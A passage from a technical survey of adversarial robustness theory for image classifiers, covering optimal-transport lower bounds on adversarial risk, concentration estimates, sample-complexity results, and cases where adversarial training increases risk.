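Adversarial risk can be low even if some images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, as long as there are few such images. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use these close pairs to calculate the exact minimum adversarial risk. An attacker can move both images in a pair to the same point, where any prediction is wrong for one of them. So if we match images into such pairs, using each image at most once, every classifier makes at least one error per pair.

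Suppose that four equally likely inputs lie on a line, with class 0 at 0 and 2, class 1 at 1 and 5, and ε = 0.6. The point at 1 conflicts with the points at 0 and 2, but it can belong to only one pair, and the point at 5 has no conflicts. The largest matching therefore has one pair, and no classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/4. A threshold at 3.5 achieves a risk of 1/4, since it misclassifies only the point at 1 and the attacker can't push any other point across it. If ε rises to 1.6, the points at 2 and 5 also conflict. We can then match 0 with 1 and 2 with 5, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is 1/2, which a constant prediction also achieves.

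With two classes, the size of the largest matching is exactly the minimum number of points that a classifier must get wrong under attack. By König's theorem on matchings, we can choose one point from each matched pair so that every conflict involves a chosen point. A classifier can then be right about all the other points under attack, because no two of them conflict.

Optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently, extends this argument to general distributions. Let C be the smallest fraction of one class's probability that must move farther than 2ε to match the other class's distribution. If the two classes are equally common, the lowest adversarial risk is (1 − C)/2.

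Bhagoji and colleagues computed the minimum for two classes from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), using 2,000 training images per class. For CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum stayed at zero until ε passed 0.2, more than six times the usual radius. In the ℓ2 norm, trained networks did worse than the minimum on all three datasets, with the largest gap on CIFAR-10.

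The lowest adversarial risk on a sample is zero exactly when no two points from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, so a minimum of zero adds no information beyond the distances. The minimum on a sample is also, on average, no higher than the minimum on the distribution, and it can be far lower. This is because the best classifier for the distribution has, on average, the same adversarial risk on a sample as on the distribution, and the classifier that best fits the sample does at least as well on that sample.

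*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) tries to correct for this by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud around it, which gives minimum risks above zero. However, the result depends on the width of the clouds, which the data don't determine.

With three or more classes, comparing pairs of images is not enough. Suppose three equally likely images, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm.

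- If the sides are 1.9ε long, the attacker can bring any two of the images together but not all three. A classifier that guesses between the two possible classes wherever two balls overlap is right half the time.
- If the sides are 1.7ε long, the attacker can move all three images to the centre, and no classifier is right more than a third of the time.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) analyse both kinds of conflict and compute the lowest possible risk using a linear program with one constraint for each group of images that the attacker can bring together. In practice, the larger groups hardly affect the result. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting quadruples, but including them did not change the computed bound.

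*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) also drops the larger groups to make the calculation tractable. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach from counting errors to losses such as cross-entropy, which networks usually minimise in training.

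Dai and colleagues also found that on three CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training could not get the risk much below 0.6 at a radius where the minimum was near zero. They interpret this as a failure to fit the training data, not a result of too few examples, and suggest that either the network is not flexible enough or the optimisation falls short.

### How fast an error region grows

Most of the theorems based on concentration of measure concern the error-region risk, which is the probability that an input lies within ε of an error, so testing them on real data requires a different measurement. Among all regions with probability at least α, we look for the one with the least probability after it is expanded by ε. That probability is a lower bound on the error-region risk of any classifier with a standard risk of at least α.

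Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimate this minimum from samples. They can't search all possible regions, because a flexible enough region could avoid the neighbourhood of every sampled image and still be close to most new ones. For ℓ∞ attacks, they consider only regions made up of everything outside a limited number of boxes. They prove that the estimate converges to the true minimum if the number of boxes and the sample size grow together at suitable rates and the search finds the best region at each stage. In practice, they use a heuristic search that draws boxes around dense clusters of images and puts the errors outside them.

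Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, use half-spaces instead, which are the best regions for standard normal data. A half-space grown by ε is still a half-space, so one can count exactly how many sampled images the larger one contains. They search for directions in which the images vary a lot compared with how far an attacker can move them.

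Both methods were tested on normally distributed data in 784 dimensions, where the correct answer is known. A region with 5% of the probability must grow to contain at least 26% when it is expanded by ε = 1. The half-space method gave 26%, but the box method gave 90%.

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives the probability of the error region before and after it grows, measured on images that the search did not use.

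| ε | Outside boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.7% → 8.1% | 5.1% → 5.3% |
| 4/255 | 6.1% → 13.7% | 5.2% → 5.7% |
| 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |

At ε = 8/255, the best possible error-region risk is therefore at most about 6.3% for a standard risk of about 5%. The 18.1% is the older method's estimate of the same quantity, not the risk of a trained network. Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their estimates with the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a standard risk of 12.7% and an adversarial risk of 53.0%. Even the box method found a region with a probability of 14.2% that grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the trained network's adversarial risk of 10.7% was much closer to the estimate of 8.3%.

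Each of these searches finds a region that achieves the value it reports, so apart from sampling error, it can overestimate the minimum but not underestimate it. The searches are therefore good evidence that concentration of measure does not force high adversarial risk on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. They don't show that anyone can train a classifier with risk this low, since it would have to classify every image outside the half-space correctly.

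### Errors on ambiguous images

The error region that grows least under perturbation may also be one that no sensible classifier would have. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) considers two normal distributions with the true boundary halfway between them. In this example, the region that grows least is a half-space on the far side of one class, where the label is obvious. A trained classifier is more likely to err near the boundary, where an error region of the same probability puts more inputs within reach of a perturbation.

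To account for this, they require the errors to fall on images that people find ambiguous. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (largest share who choose any other label).

Label uncertainty measures how much people disagree with an image's assigned label. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. If 60% of people call an image labelled "cat" a cat and 40% call it a dog, its label uncertainty is 0.8. CIFAR-10H contains labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so label uncertainty can be calculated for each image. The average is below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassify.

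Zhang and Evans then searched for the error region that grows least among those with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For ε = 8/255 and a standard risk of 8%, the estimated limit on robust accuracy (one minus the adversarial risk) fell from about 90% without this requirement to about 82% with it. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%. Label uncertainty thus accounts for about a third of the gap between the 90% limit and the network's accuracy.

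The 82% is not a proven upper limit, because a better search might find a region that grows less, and the threshold of 0.17 describes the errors of existing networks, which future networks may not share. Ambiguous images directly explain few of the failures. When Zhang and Evans let a robust network abstain on the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy on the rest rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

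### What people see in attacked images

An attack can also make a clear image ambiguous. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack with ε = 8/255 had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which would limit human accuracy to about 90%, compared with the 74% their network reached.

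They also trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic images of varying quality, and extrapolated the results to unlimited data and computation. The predicted robust accuracy again levelled off near 90%. This agreement is suggestive, but the human study was small and the extrapolation extends far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while training their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹.

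The human figure of 90% is an upper limit only for classifiers that agree with people. If an altered image of a horse looks like a deer, but real photographs of deer almost never come close to that exact image, a classifier can keep calling it a horse and lose almost no accuracy. People might also score differently against an attack designed to fool them, since these attacks targeted a network.

The measured separation of 0.212 is consistent with these results because it only compares images within the dataset, and people recognise many other images as deer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrates the same problem on MNIST. For each digit, its attack searches for the closest digit of another class, allowing transformations that don't change which digit it is, and uses the result to construct an altered image. Some altered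 images were within the radius at which a network was certifiably robust, and the network kept the old label for them when people gave a new one. The network is right about such an image under the original-label definition but wrong under the error-region definition.

### Changing the images but not the labels

All these measurements also depend on how the images encode their content. Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, which leaves the digits just as readable. They trained a network with a method that also proves an upper limit on its adversarial risk. On the rounded images, the standard risk was 2.35% and the proven limit was 3.00%, compared with a limit of 37.70% on the original images.

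For the rounded images, we can prove separation without a sample. Two different images differ by exactly 1 in at least one pixel, so if ε is below 1/2, a classifier can undo any ℓ∞ attack by rounding each pixel again. The lowest adversarial risk therefore equals the lowest standard risk, whatever the distribution of digits.

Ding and colleagues also altered the datasets more gradually. They smoothed the MNIST digits to create intermediate shades of grey, and "saturated" the CIFAR-10 images by pushing pixel values away from 1/2. They trained and tested a new network on each version, so the training and test images were always altered in the same way. Ordinarily trained networks were about equally accurate on every version, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks changed a lot. Robust accuracy also changed when they adjusted the brightness curve of the CIFAR-10 images, as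 different lighting might.

They looked for an explanation in the distances between classes, the volume available to the attacker, the size of the network and the amount of data, but found no definitive one. Robust accuracy measured on one dataset may therefore not carry over to another version of the same task.

### Which assumptions the measurements support

At the usual ℓ∞ radii, the evidence supports the assumption that images in these datasets are more than 2ε from almost every sampled image of another class. It also counts against the idea that image data are so concentrated that high adversarial risk is unavoidable. The attack appears to change the correct label for roughly a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images, contrary to the assumption that it never does.

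We do not know how much probability the distribution places within 2ε of another class. Distances and matchings in a sample tend to underestimate this overlap, and in thousands of dimensions even a very large sample may contain no close pair. Human judgements can help classify images that lie between the sampled ones, but they do not measure how likely those images are.

A learner may not be able to find a perfectly robust classifier from the data, even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point with a family of distributions that all have such a classifier. A learning algorithm can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs from each distribution, but this does not imply that any algorithm can learn to be robust.

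## Small samples, and when adversarial training raises adversarial risk

With unlimited data, fully minimising adversarial risk over a family of classifiers cannot give a less robust classifier than ordinary training over the same family, because the ordinarily trained classifier also belongs to that family. With a finite sample, this guarantee covers only the training examples. If there are fewer examples than adjustable parameters, many classifiers may label every training example correctly even under attack, yet differ greatly on new inputs. Ordinary and adversarial training then produce different classifiers from among these, and the ordinarily trained one can be more robust.

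### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much extra data robust classification needs when two equally common classes are normally distributed. The label y is 1 or −1, and an input x has d coordinates with mean yμ and independent noise of standard deviation σ. The vector μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about ±1, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner averages yx over the training examples to get the weights w of a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of w·x.

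A single example is enough for a standard risk of at most 1%. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the same learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Other learners can do little better. When σ is of order d^(1/4) and there are fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learner has an average adversarial risk of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is about the risk of a constant prediction. The average includes a random choice of μ.

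The gap arises because w is μ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate, where n is the number of examples. On an unaltered input, the noise mostly cancels across coordinates while the signal adds up to about d. An attacker prevents this cancellation by pushing each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When noise dominates the weights, this sum is about 0.8dσ/√n, so the attack outweighs the signal until n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ².

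For example, suppose d is a million, every coordinate of μ is 1, σ = 20 and ε = 1/4. With one training example, the standard risk is about 0.6% and the adversarial risk is almost 100%. With 25, the adversarial risk is about 1.6%. For an input with only 3,072 coordinates, ε²√d is at most 3.5 in the range of ε that the theorem covers. The model therefore shows how the gap grows with dimension, but not how large it is for images.

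The gap also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues consider a second model in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for low standard risk, and linear classifiers need many more to be robust. But rounding undoes any ℓ∞ attack with ε below 1, as it did for the rounded MNIST images, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one example to be robust. In their experiments, adding a similar thresholding layer to a network reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

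"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" reports results for networks trained on subsets of three image datasets. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with 87% of unaltered test images.

### Unlabelled examples

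The additional examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for the same normal model using self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones.
3. Train the final classifier on the guessed labels.

Suppose that n₀ labelled examples are enough for a standard risk of at most 1/3. With labelled data alone, 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples are enough to bring the adversarial risk down to 0.1%. Self-training reaches the same adversarial risk with n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(d/n₀) times as many unlabelled ones. The number of inputs proven to be enough is 72 times larger for self-training, but it needs no more than the original n₀ labels.

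Self-training works here because most of the guessed labels are right. Each right guess adds μ to the average and each wrong one subtracts it, so the average still points along μ while the noise shrinks. Unlabelled inputs that belong to neither class weaken this effect. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/α. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for the normal model.

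Carmon and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled data directly on SVHN. At ε = 4/255, adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and restoring the true labels raised it only to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection raised robust accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave a standard accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of zero, so the extra images improve robustness only if the final step trains the model against attacks.

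### Attacks aimed at the signal

In the normal model, too little data leaves a classifier vulnerable. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows that too little data can also make adversarial training worse than ordinary training. In the paper's model, the first coordinate of an input is r/2 for class 1 and −r/2 for the other class, so it determines the label. The other d − 1 coordinates are independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The training set has n examples, with n < d − 1, and the attacker can change only the first coordinate.

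If the attack radius is below r/2, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has zero standard and adversarial risk. Training has to find this classifier among the many that fit the examples. With the logistic loss, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. Adversarial training approaches the classifier with the largest margin under attack. Below, s is the attack radius in training and ε is the radius at test time.

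1. Split the unit-length weight vector into a weight a on the signal and a weight b on some direction in the noise coordinates, with a² + b² = 1.
2. Because there are more noise coordinates than examples, some direction in the noise separates the training classes by chance. Let γ be the largest margin that the noise alone can provide. It is typically close to σ√((d − 1)/n).
3. The training attack moves every example towards the true boundary, which reduces its signal from r/2 to r/2 − s. The best margin for given a and b is then a(r/2 − s) + bγ.
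4. This margin is largest when a and b are in the ratio r/2 − s to γ.

A larger training radius therefore shifts weight from the signal to the noise. The boundary tilts towards a direction that separates the training examples only by coincidence and is useless on new inputs. On a new input, the attacker leaves r/2 − ε of the signal, while the noise adds a normal error with standard deviation bσ to the score. With Φ as before, the adversarial risk is

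Φ(−(r/2 − s)(r/2 − ε) / (σγ)).

Clarysse and colleagues prove that for every ε below r/2, the adversarial risk rises with the training radius s, with probability 1 over the draw of the training set. Setting ε to 0 shows that the standard risk rises too. They also give a lower bound on the increase that holds with high probability.

Training against the attack eventually reduces boundary susceptibility, as intended. The table shows the formula's results for one of their settings, with d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 6, σ = 1 and ε = 2.5, taking γ = 4.47.

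| Training radius s | Standard risk | Susceptibility | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 40.5% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
| 2.5 | 36.9% | 20.8% | 47.8% |

Between s = 1 and s = 2.5, susceptibility falls by about 20 percentage points, but standard risk rises by about 28. Changing the signal rarely fools a classifier that hardly uses it, but such a classifier is also close to guessing. At small training radii, susceptibility also rises, as Clarysse and colleagues found in simulations too.

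An experiment tested the theorem by running logistic regression on five random datasets with d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12, σ = 1 and ε = 4. Training ran for up to ten million passes through the data because logistic regression approaches the largest margin very slowly. The adversarial risk rose with the training radius s, as predicted. The formula gives a risk of about 0.4% for ordinary training and 18.5% for s = 4. In further simulations with 10,000 coordinates, the harm from adversarial training grew as the number of examples fell, then shrank when there were too few for ordinary training to find the signal either.

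The harm disappears with enough data. When examples greatly outnumber coordinates, chance patterns in the noise no longer separate the training classes, and the learner has to use the signal.

Whether adversarial training raises adversarial risk also depends on the attack. An ℓ2 attacker with radius s reduces the margin of every unit-length weight vector by s, so the same classifier has the largest margin with and without the attack. An ℓ∞ attacker reduces the margin by s times the sum of the absolute weights. For s = 0.1 and 1,000 coordinates, that reduction is about 2.5 for a classifier that spreads its weight over the noise, but only 0.1 for one that uses only the signal. Adversarial training against this attacker therefore shifts weight towards the signal. Clarysse and colleagues extend their theorem to ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes across all coordinates. The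 strongest such attack changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, which is the signal coordinate if the signal is strong enough.

### The same effect on images

For photographs, Clarysse and colleagues use attacks that hide part of the object but leave it recognisable. In one experiment, the attacker could black out any 2 × 2 block of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The training set had 500 images, 50 from each class. The attacker tried the four most promising positions during training and every position at test time. The table compares ordinary and adversarial training for four network architectures.

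| Network | Standard risk | Susceptibility | Boundary error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 20% → 14% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 17% → 15% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 15% → 15% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 19% → 15% | 60% → 65% |

For two of the networks, adversarial risk rose even though susceptibility fell by more than standard risk rose. Much of the fall in susceptibility was on images that the network got wrong anyway, where stability does not reduce adversarial risk. The boundary error, which leaves those images out, fell by less than standard risk rose in all four cases, so adversarial risk rose in each, though only slightly for ResNet34. With larger training sets, adversarial training reduced adversarial risk.

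Searching more positions during training increased the adversarial risk at this sample size, because it raised the standard risk by more than it lowered susceptibility. This result contradicts the usual advice to train against the strongest available attack.

Experiments on photographs of water birds and land birds against random backgrounds showed the same pattern. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird, or blur it as if it were moving. Under the lighting attack, adversarial training raised adversarial risk when there were fewer than 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. Under motion blur, it raised the risk with 20 images and lowered it with 50. Early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data is lowest, reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, the average adversarial risk was 33.5% after adversarial training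 and 29.1% after ordinary training.

These experiments used very small training sets, and the bird classifier was pretrained on a large image collection. They are good evidence that the effect occurs outside the linear model, but they give no reason to expect it in the usual ℓ∞ experiments on full datasets.

### When more data raises the standard risk

More data need not improve an adversarially trained classifier at every step. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study normally distributed classes with a mean of ±μ in each coordinate and an ℓ∞ attacker. They limit every weight to the range from −W to W, train on the linear loss −y(w·x), and measure the same loss on unaltered test data. They distinguish three regimes:

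- **Weak attacker.** If ε is well below μ, every additional example lowers the expected loss.
- **Medium attacker.** If ε is just below μ, the loss first falls, then rises, then falls again. The rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.
- **Strong attacker.** If ε is above μ, every additional example beyond some sample size raises the loss.

The weak and strong regimes are easy to check in one dimension. Let u be the average of yx over the training examples. The learner maximises wu − ε|w|, so it sets w to W if u is above ε, to −W if u is below −ε, and to 0 otherwise. With few examples, u varies widely and is more often above ε than below −ε, so the classifier does better on average than one with w = 0. With many examples, u settles near μ, so if μ is below ε, the learner sets w to 0 and the classifier ignores the input.

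By the same calculation, if ε is below μ, each additional example makes u more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the expected loss keeps falling as the training set grows. The theorem's claim about the medium regime therefore does not follow from the paper's definition of the classifier.

Simulations with a different loss are better evidence for that regime. Min and colleagues fitted a single threshold that minimised the number of errors under attack, with μ = σ = 1. For ε between 0.7 and 1, the standard risk rose with the sample size and later fell. A likely reason is that such an attack makes the classes overlap almost completely, so the number of training errors hardly depends on the threshold. The threshold with the fewest training errors can then fall almost anywhere in the range of the data by chance, and this range widens as the sample grows. The risk falls once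 there are enough examples to locate the right threshold.

In the strong regime, by contrast, the harm persists however much data is added. Min and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of points, one from each class, at heights μ and −μ in widely spaced columns. The classifier chooses a boundary height for each column, leaving it at 0 where it has seen no data. If ε exceeds 2μ, protecting a training point from attack moves the boundary past the other point in the pair, which the classifier then gets wrong. As training covers more columns, the standard risk rises from 0 towards 1/2.

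At the same time, the adversarial risk falls from 1 towards 1/2, the lowest value possible for this ε. More data therefore bring the classifier closer to the goal of adversarial training, but robustness against an attacker this strong requires losing accuracy. In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training moves the classifier further from that goal.

### Learning a boundary of any shape

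The learners in these normal models fit a linear rule, so they need only a modest amount of data. Morris and colleagues study a learner that can label the sampled points in any way and chooses the labelling with the lowest adversarial risk on the sample. They prove that, if n is large enough, its boundary is with high probability as close to the Bayes boundary as their results guarantee when the distribution is known. In addition to their earlier conditions, they assume that the data fill a bounded region where neither class density comes close to zero.

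Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the required n is of order

- ε^(−3d/2) for a distance of order √ε, if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- ε^(−(2+κ)d) for a distance of order ε, if it is smooth, where κ can be any positive number.

With ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, these numbers of examples are about 10¹⁵ and more than 10²⁰. Morris and colleagues suspect that about ε^(−d) examples would be enough (roughly one in every ball of radius ε), but this also grows exponentially with the dimension. The result only gives a sufficient number of examples, and a learner that exploits structure in the data may need far fewer.

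### Balls around training points

One such structure is a low-dimensional surface. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, a learner only has to be right on the surface to be accurate, but to be robust it has to be right everywhere within ε of the surface, a region that extends in all d dimensions. Adversarial training directly controls predictions only in balls around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, prove that for a fixed number of examples, the share of the region inside these balls goes to zero as d grows.

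The simplest case is a line segment of length 1 with an ℓ2 attack radius of 0.1. Five evenly spaced balls of radius 0.1 cover the whole segment. The region within 0.1 of the segment is a tube, and in 3,072 dimensions the five balls fill at most about 2.3% of its volume. This fraction is small because almost all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, and a ball reaches that surface only directly beside its centre.

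Coverage gets far worse as the surface gains dimensions. For a flat surface with 35 dimensions (the estimate quoted earlier for CIFAR-10), a grid of balls that covers the surface fills less than 10⁻³⁰ of the surrounding region. The attacks used in training therefore cannot reach most of the places a real attack can, according to *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019).

Other learners use the same examples better. Suppose that the surfaces of different classes are at least 2R apart, with R greater than ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two learners:

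- A learner that is only guaranteed to be right within R of each training point needs a training point within R − ε of every point on the surface.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, can manage with twice that spacing. A point within ε of its own class's surface is at least 2R − ε from any other class, so it is enough to have a training example of its own class closer than that.

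For two parallel flat surfaces, the first learner therefore needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, or about 185,000 times as many when k = 35. The number of examples each learner needs still grows exponentially with k.

The coverage theorem limits what training on balls can guarantee, but a particular network may still classify points between the balls correctly. For example, a linear classifier fitted to two well-separated flat surfaces can be correct throughout the region even though the balls cover almost none of it. The theorem shows that low adversarial loss on the training set is weak evidence of low adversarial risk, unless something else determines how the classifier behaves away from the training points.

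*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) reports experiments in which test points far from the training data remained easy to attack after adversarial training. The paper's "blind-spot attack" exploits this by rescaling and shifting an image's pixel values before attacking it. It had high success rates against adversarially trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

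More training data can bring ordinary test images closer to a training example, though only slowly in many dimensions. If the data source never produces rescaled images, more data from it does not help with them, and they do not count towards the adversarial risk on the original distribution. A network can therefore have a low measured risk and still fail when an attacker chooses the starting image.

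## What the model class and the training procedure must provide

Adversarial training can fail even with unlimited data. It achieves a low adversarial risk only if some classifier has a low adversarial risk on the distribution, the model class contains a classifier close to that one, and the training procedure finds it. A larger network can help only if the model class is the obstacle. A better training procedure cannot help if the class contains no robust classifier.

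Whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the data and the attacker, as in the earlier matching calculation. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) restate that result in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*. If every label is certain, the lowest adversarial risk is the smallest amount of probability one must remove from the data distribution to leave the two classes 2ε apart.

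### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which ordinary training gives a fragile classifier no matter how much data it uses. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent and normal, with mean ηy and variance 1.

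With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.6% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong for only about 3 inputs in 100,000.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can move every weak feature by 0.1 against the label. The average of these features then has mean −0.06y, and its sign is almost always wrong. The same attacker cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the first feature therefore has 5% standard risk and 5% adversarial risk.

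A linear classifier gains 0.04 in expected score for each unit of weight on a weak feature, but the attacker can take away 0.1. Ordinary training accounts only for the gain. Tsipras and colleagues analyse linear classifiers with weights of unit length that minimise the expected hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). They prove that if η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1% for any ε of at least 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss over the same class gives an accuracy of p on both measures for any such ε below 1.

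A neural network could not do better than 5% here. The attacker can shift the weak features by 2η, which gives them the same distribution as in the other class. An attacked input whose first feature is right is then indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the other class whose first feature is wrong. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common (0.95 against 0.05), and any prediction that is right for the rare inputs is wrong for the common ones. A classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Changing the model class cannot remove this conflict between standard and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data distribution.

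### Conflicts that come from a simple model class

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, doubts that image data have a conflict of this kind, since people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly. Nakkiran suggests instead that the classifiers in use are too simple, and supports this explanation with different distributions, on which robust classifiers do exist.

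In one example Nakkiran analyzes, each of n coordinates equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise, and the attack radius is 1/2. This is close to the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, but here the learner may know the distribution exactly. Nakkiran proves that the adversarial risk of every linear classifier stays above a positive constant for all n. Among classifiers that give equal weight to some coordinates and none to the rest, the adversarial risk approaches 1 as the standard risk approaches 0. Rounding each coordinate before classifying undoes the attack, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues.

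The table compares the two constructions, using n = 40,000 for Nakkiran's.

| Distribution | Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, ε = 0.1 | Average of the weak features | 0.003% | Almost 100% |
| | First feature only | 5% | 5% |
| Nakkiran, ε = 1/2 | One coordinate | 49% | 49% |
| | Sum of three coordinates | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| | Sum of all coordinates | 0.003% | Almost 100% |
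| | Sum of all coordinates after rounding | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Rounding is only a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran gives another example in which robustness requires a far more complex classifier. Let z be a string of n random bits, and let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string. The input consists of z and one extra coordinate equal to εg(z), and the label is g(z). A classifier that reads only the extra coordinate has perfect standard accuracy, but an attacker with radius ε can make that coordinate the same for both classes. A robust classifier therefore has to compute g(z) from the other coordinates. If ε is below 1/2, it can recover z by rounding them.

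If g is a typical random function, any program that predicts it noticeably better than guessing needs time exponential in n. A lookup table would have zero adversarial risk, but no network of practical size could represent it, so adversarially training a network of that size would end with a risk of about 1/2.

Nakkiran concedes that nature is unlikely to produce such a function, and suggests that g might only need to be hard for the networks in use. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks became more robust and that small ones sometimes collapsed to predicting a single class. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show how much of the remaining adversarial risk on images a larger network could remove.

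### Losses that stand in for counting errors

A network usually outputs a score s and predicts class 1 where the score is positive. The number of errors gives no useful gradient, so training minimises a smoother loss, φ(s) for class 1 and φ(−s) for class 0, each at the worst allowed alteration. The logistic loss, φ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)), is a common convex choice. Driving the expected logistic loss to its minimum also drives the standard risk to its minimum when there is no attacker, but driving the expected worst-case loss to its minimum can fail to do the same for the worst-case risk.

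Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, give a simple example. Class 1 always has x = 1, class 0 always has x = −1, and the attacker can move either input to the other point. Suppose the score is 0.01 at x = 1 and −0.01 at x = −1. The adversarial logistic loss is 0.698, barely above its minimum of 0.693, which is reached when the score is zero everywhere. Yet the attacker can change both predictions, so the adversarial risk is 1, twice that of a constant prediction. Shrinking the scores toward zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, but the adversarial risk stays at 1.

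The problem arises when the best attack makes both classes equally likely at some point, because a convex loss is then lowest there at a score of zero. Tiny scores on either side of zero barely increase the loss, but they can let the attacker produce either prediction.

Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, states the uniqueness condition mentioned earlier precisely. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A and B are equivalent if every set that contains A ∩ B and lies inside A ∪ B is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. When the data distribution has a density, minimising a convex adversarial loss is guaranteed to minimise the adversarial risk if and only if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent.

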